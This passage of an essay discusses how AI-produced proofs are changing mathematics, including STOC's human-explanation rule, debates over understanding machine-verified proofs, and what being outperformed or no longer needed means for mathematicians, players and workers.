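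Fortnow explains in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that such an algorithm could also find a proof of any theorem that had a reasonably short one. So the outcome he would like best would leave people very few theorems to prove. His prediction that P versus NP will remain unsolved offers little reassurance to anyone hoping to stay useful, because he admits in the same post that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI would be finding proofs by now, and he doesn't expect humans to solve the problem either.

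### Understanding what a machine has proved

According to Tao, solving hard problems used to bring other benefits, such as new techniques, trained students and a community that understood the results. Mathematicians could therefore reward whoever solved a problem first and trust that the rest would follow. With AI, proofs may pile up faster than people can absorb them. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first, and more for explaining results, checking them and working them into the theory that students learn. He considers a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even when a computer has verified it.

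The Riemann proof arrived as about 17 million lines of code. Computers have checked every step, so the theorem is true, but McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why". Scholze has a similar complaint about some new record-setting elliptic curves (a kind of equation important in number theory). An earlier record came with a geometric explanation, but the newer ones came with only the equations.

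STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every paper for its 2027 conference to come with a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a human author explains the ideas. Its committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. Reviewers may reject a technically strong paper solely because the talk is poor. Authors may use AI in their research, but not to give the talk.

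The committee also had practical reasons for the rules. It worried about getting too many papers, and submissions did roughly double, from about 800 at each of the previous two conferences to 1,665. It also didn't want speakers who couldn't answer basic questions. The committee calls the rules experiments, but under them an important and correct result is no longer enough to get a paper accepted.

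But explaining proofs may not remain human work for long. Within ten days of the Riemann announcement, according to McBurnett, a group at Anthropic working with Claude had cut the proof to about 300,000 lines, and Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at Waterloo, had published a 265-page explanation that three AI systems wrote under his direction. Tao finds AI's mathematical writing uneven because it often dwells on trivial steps and rushes through the interesting ones, but he expects it to improve. If AI also becomes the best at explaining proofs, people will be no more needed to explain them than to find them.

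Anyone who wants to understand the proof will still have to think it through themselves, however good the explanation. Machines are least able to take away this part of mathematics, which resembles playing chess well for its own sake. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) calls for mathematicians to give up the "ownership culture", in which they compete to be first, and to value understanding and judgement instead. That would suit people who enjoy understanding things more than it would suit people who, like Lee, need to be at the top.

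In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, the Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman (2026) argues that mathematicians are still needed for two other reasons. The first is that only people can decide which mathematics matters to people, and they can do this credibly only if many of them are actively doing mathematics. The second is that society needs many mathematically trained people to keep humans in charge of machines that do most of the thinking. The first argument is fairly strong, since AI could suggest interesting questions but couldn't be interested in them for us. The second works only if mathematical training would let people judge the work of systems far more capable than they are, and Rost gives strong reasons to doubt that it would.

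### Changing what counts

Critics accuse mathematicians of moving the goalposts, because they began to stress understanding just as AI started to prove hard theorems. People in general may do something similar. *The AI Effect* (Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, 2023) distinguished attributes that people see as distinctively human, such as having a personality, morals and relationships, from those they think humans share with AI, such as using logic. In its experiments, participants who read about advances in AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human than did participants who read about something unrelated, such as the remarkable abilities of trees.

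People might do this to protect their self-esteem, or they might have noticed something true, just as someone who loses a job may realise that their family mattered more all along. It's hard to tell from the experiments which explanation is right, and a rating given shortly after reading an article may not reflect a lasting change of mind. The experiments also don't show that the news made anyone's life worse.

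Mathematicians have some defence against the charge of moving the goalposts. Buzzard concedes that a few years ago many of them would have agreed that the biggest prizes went to whoever proved the hardest theorems. But in 1994, long before ChatGPT, the Fields medallist William Thurston argued that mathematicians should measure their success by whether they help people understand mathematics. Braverman accepts the charge, but points out that if someone discovered how to make gold cheaply, nobody would accuse appraisers of moving the goalposts when they lowered its price.

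### Where no rule keeps machines out

The three things the village baker valued have fared differently in each field.

| Field | Being the best | Being needed | Doing it well for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Only among humans | Players had little to lose | Survives |
| Go | Only among humans, which wasn't enough for Lee | Players had little to lose | Survives for many players, but not for Lee |
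| Mathematics | Lost on many famous problems | Shrinking for proofs, uncertain for explanation and oversight | Survives for people who can still afford the time |

Being outperformed harmed Lee, so it can matter in itself. But other players faced the same machines and carried on, which suggests that the harm depends on what a person wanted from the game. Mathematicians' distress seems to have more to do with whether they are still needed.

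Games are also unusually well protected. A chess tournament bars programs because people came to see humans play. A company that needs a contract translated has no such reason to exclude AI, and will probably choose whatever is accurate and cheap. If it chooses AI, the translator loses income as well as standing, and might have to give up most of the work even if they still love it.

AI won't necessarily start with the tasks people would be glad to lose. Ranjit, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, found that tasks workers associate with agency or happiness may be disproportionately exposed to AI. Exposure doesn't mean AI will replace the worker, and AI might help with an enjoyable task without spoiling it. But a worker left with only the dull parts of a job could lose the sense of achievement and be as tired as before at the end of the day.

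If everyone's welfare were guaranteed, the translator would no longer have to worry about money, but might still miss being needed. Many people retire happily, so people can live well without being needed at work. But retired people usually have friends or grandchildren who want them in particular. A more capable machine doesn't automatically replace them. For example, a child with a fever wants her own father, even if a machine would be better at taking her temperature.

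Governments could reserve some decisions for humans, as chess tournaments do when they bar programs. Without programs, the players make worse moves but nobody gets hurt, whereas people might die if a health ministry barred a better AI system. People who want humans to go on governing can take some comfort from how well chess players have adapted, but they need to justify the risk to lives, which chess players have never had to do.
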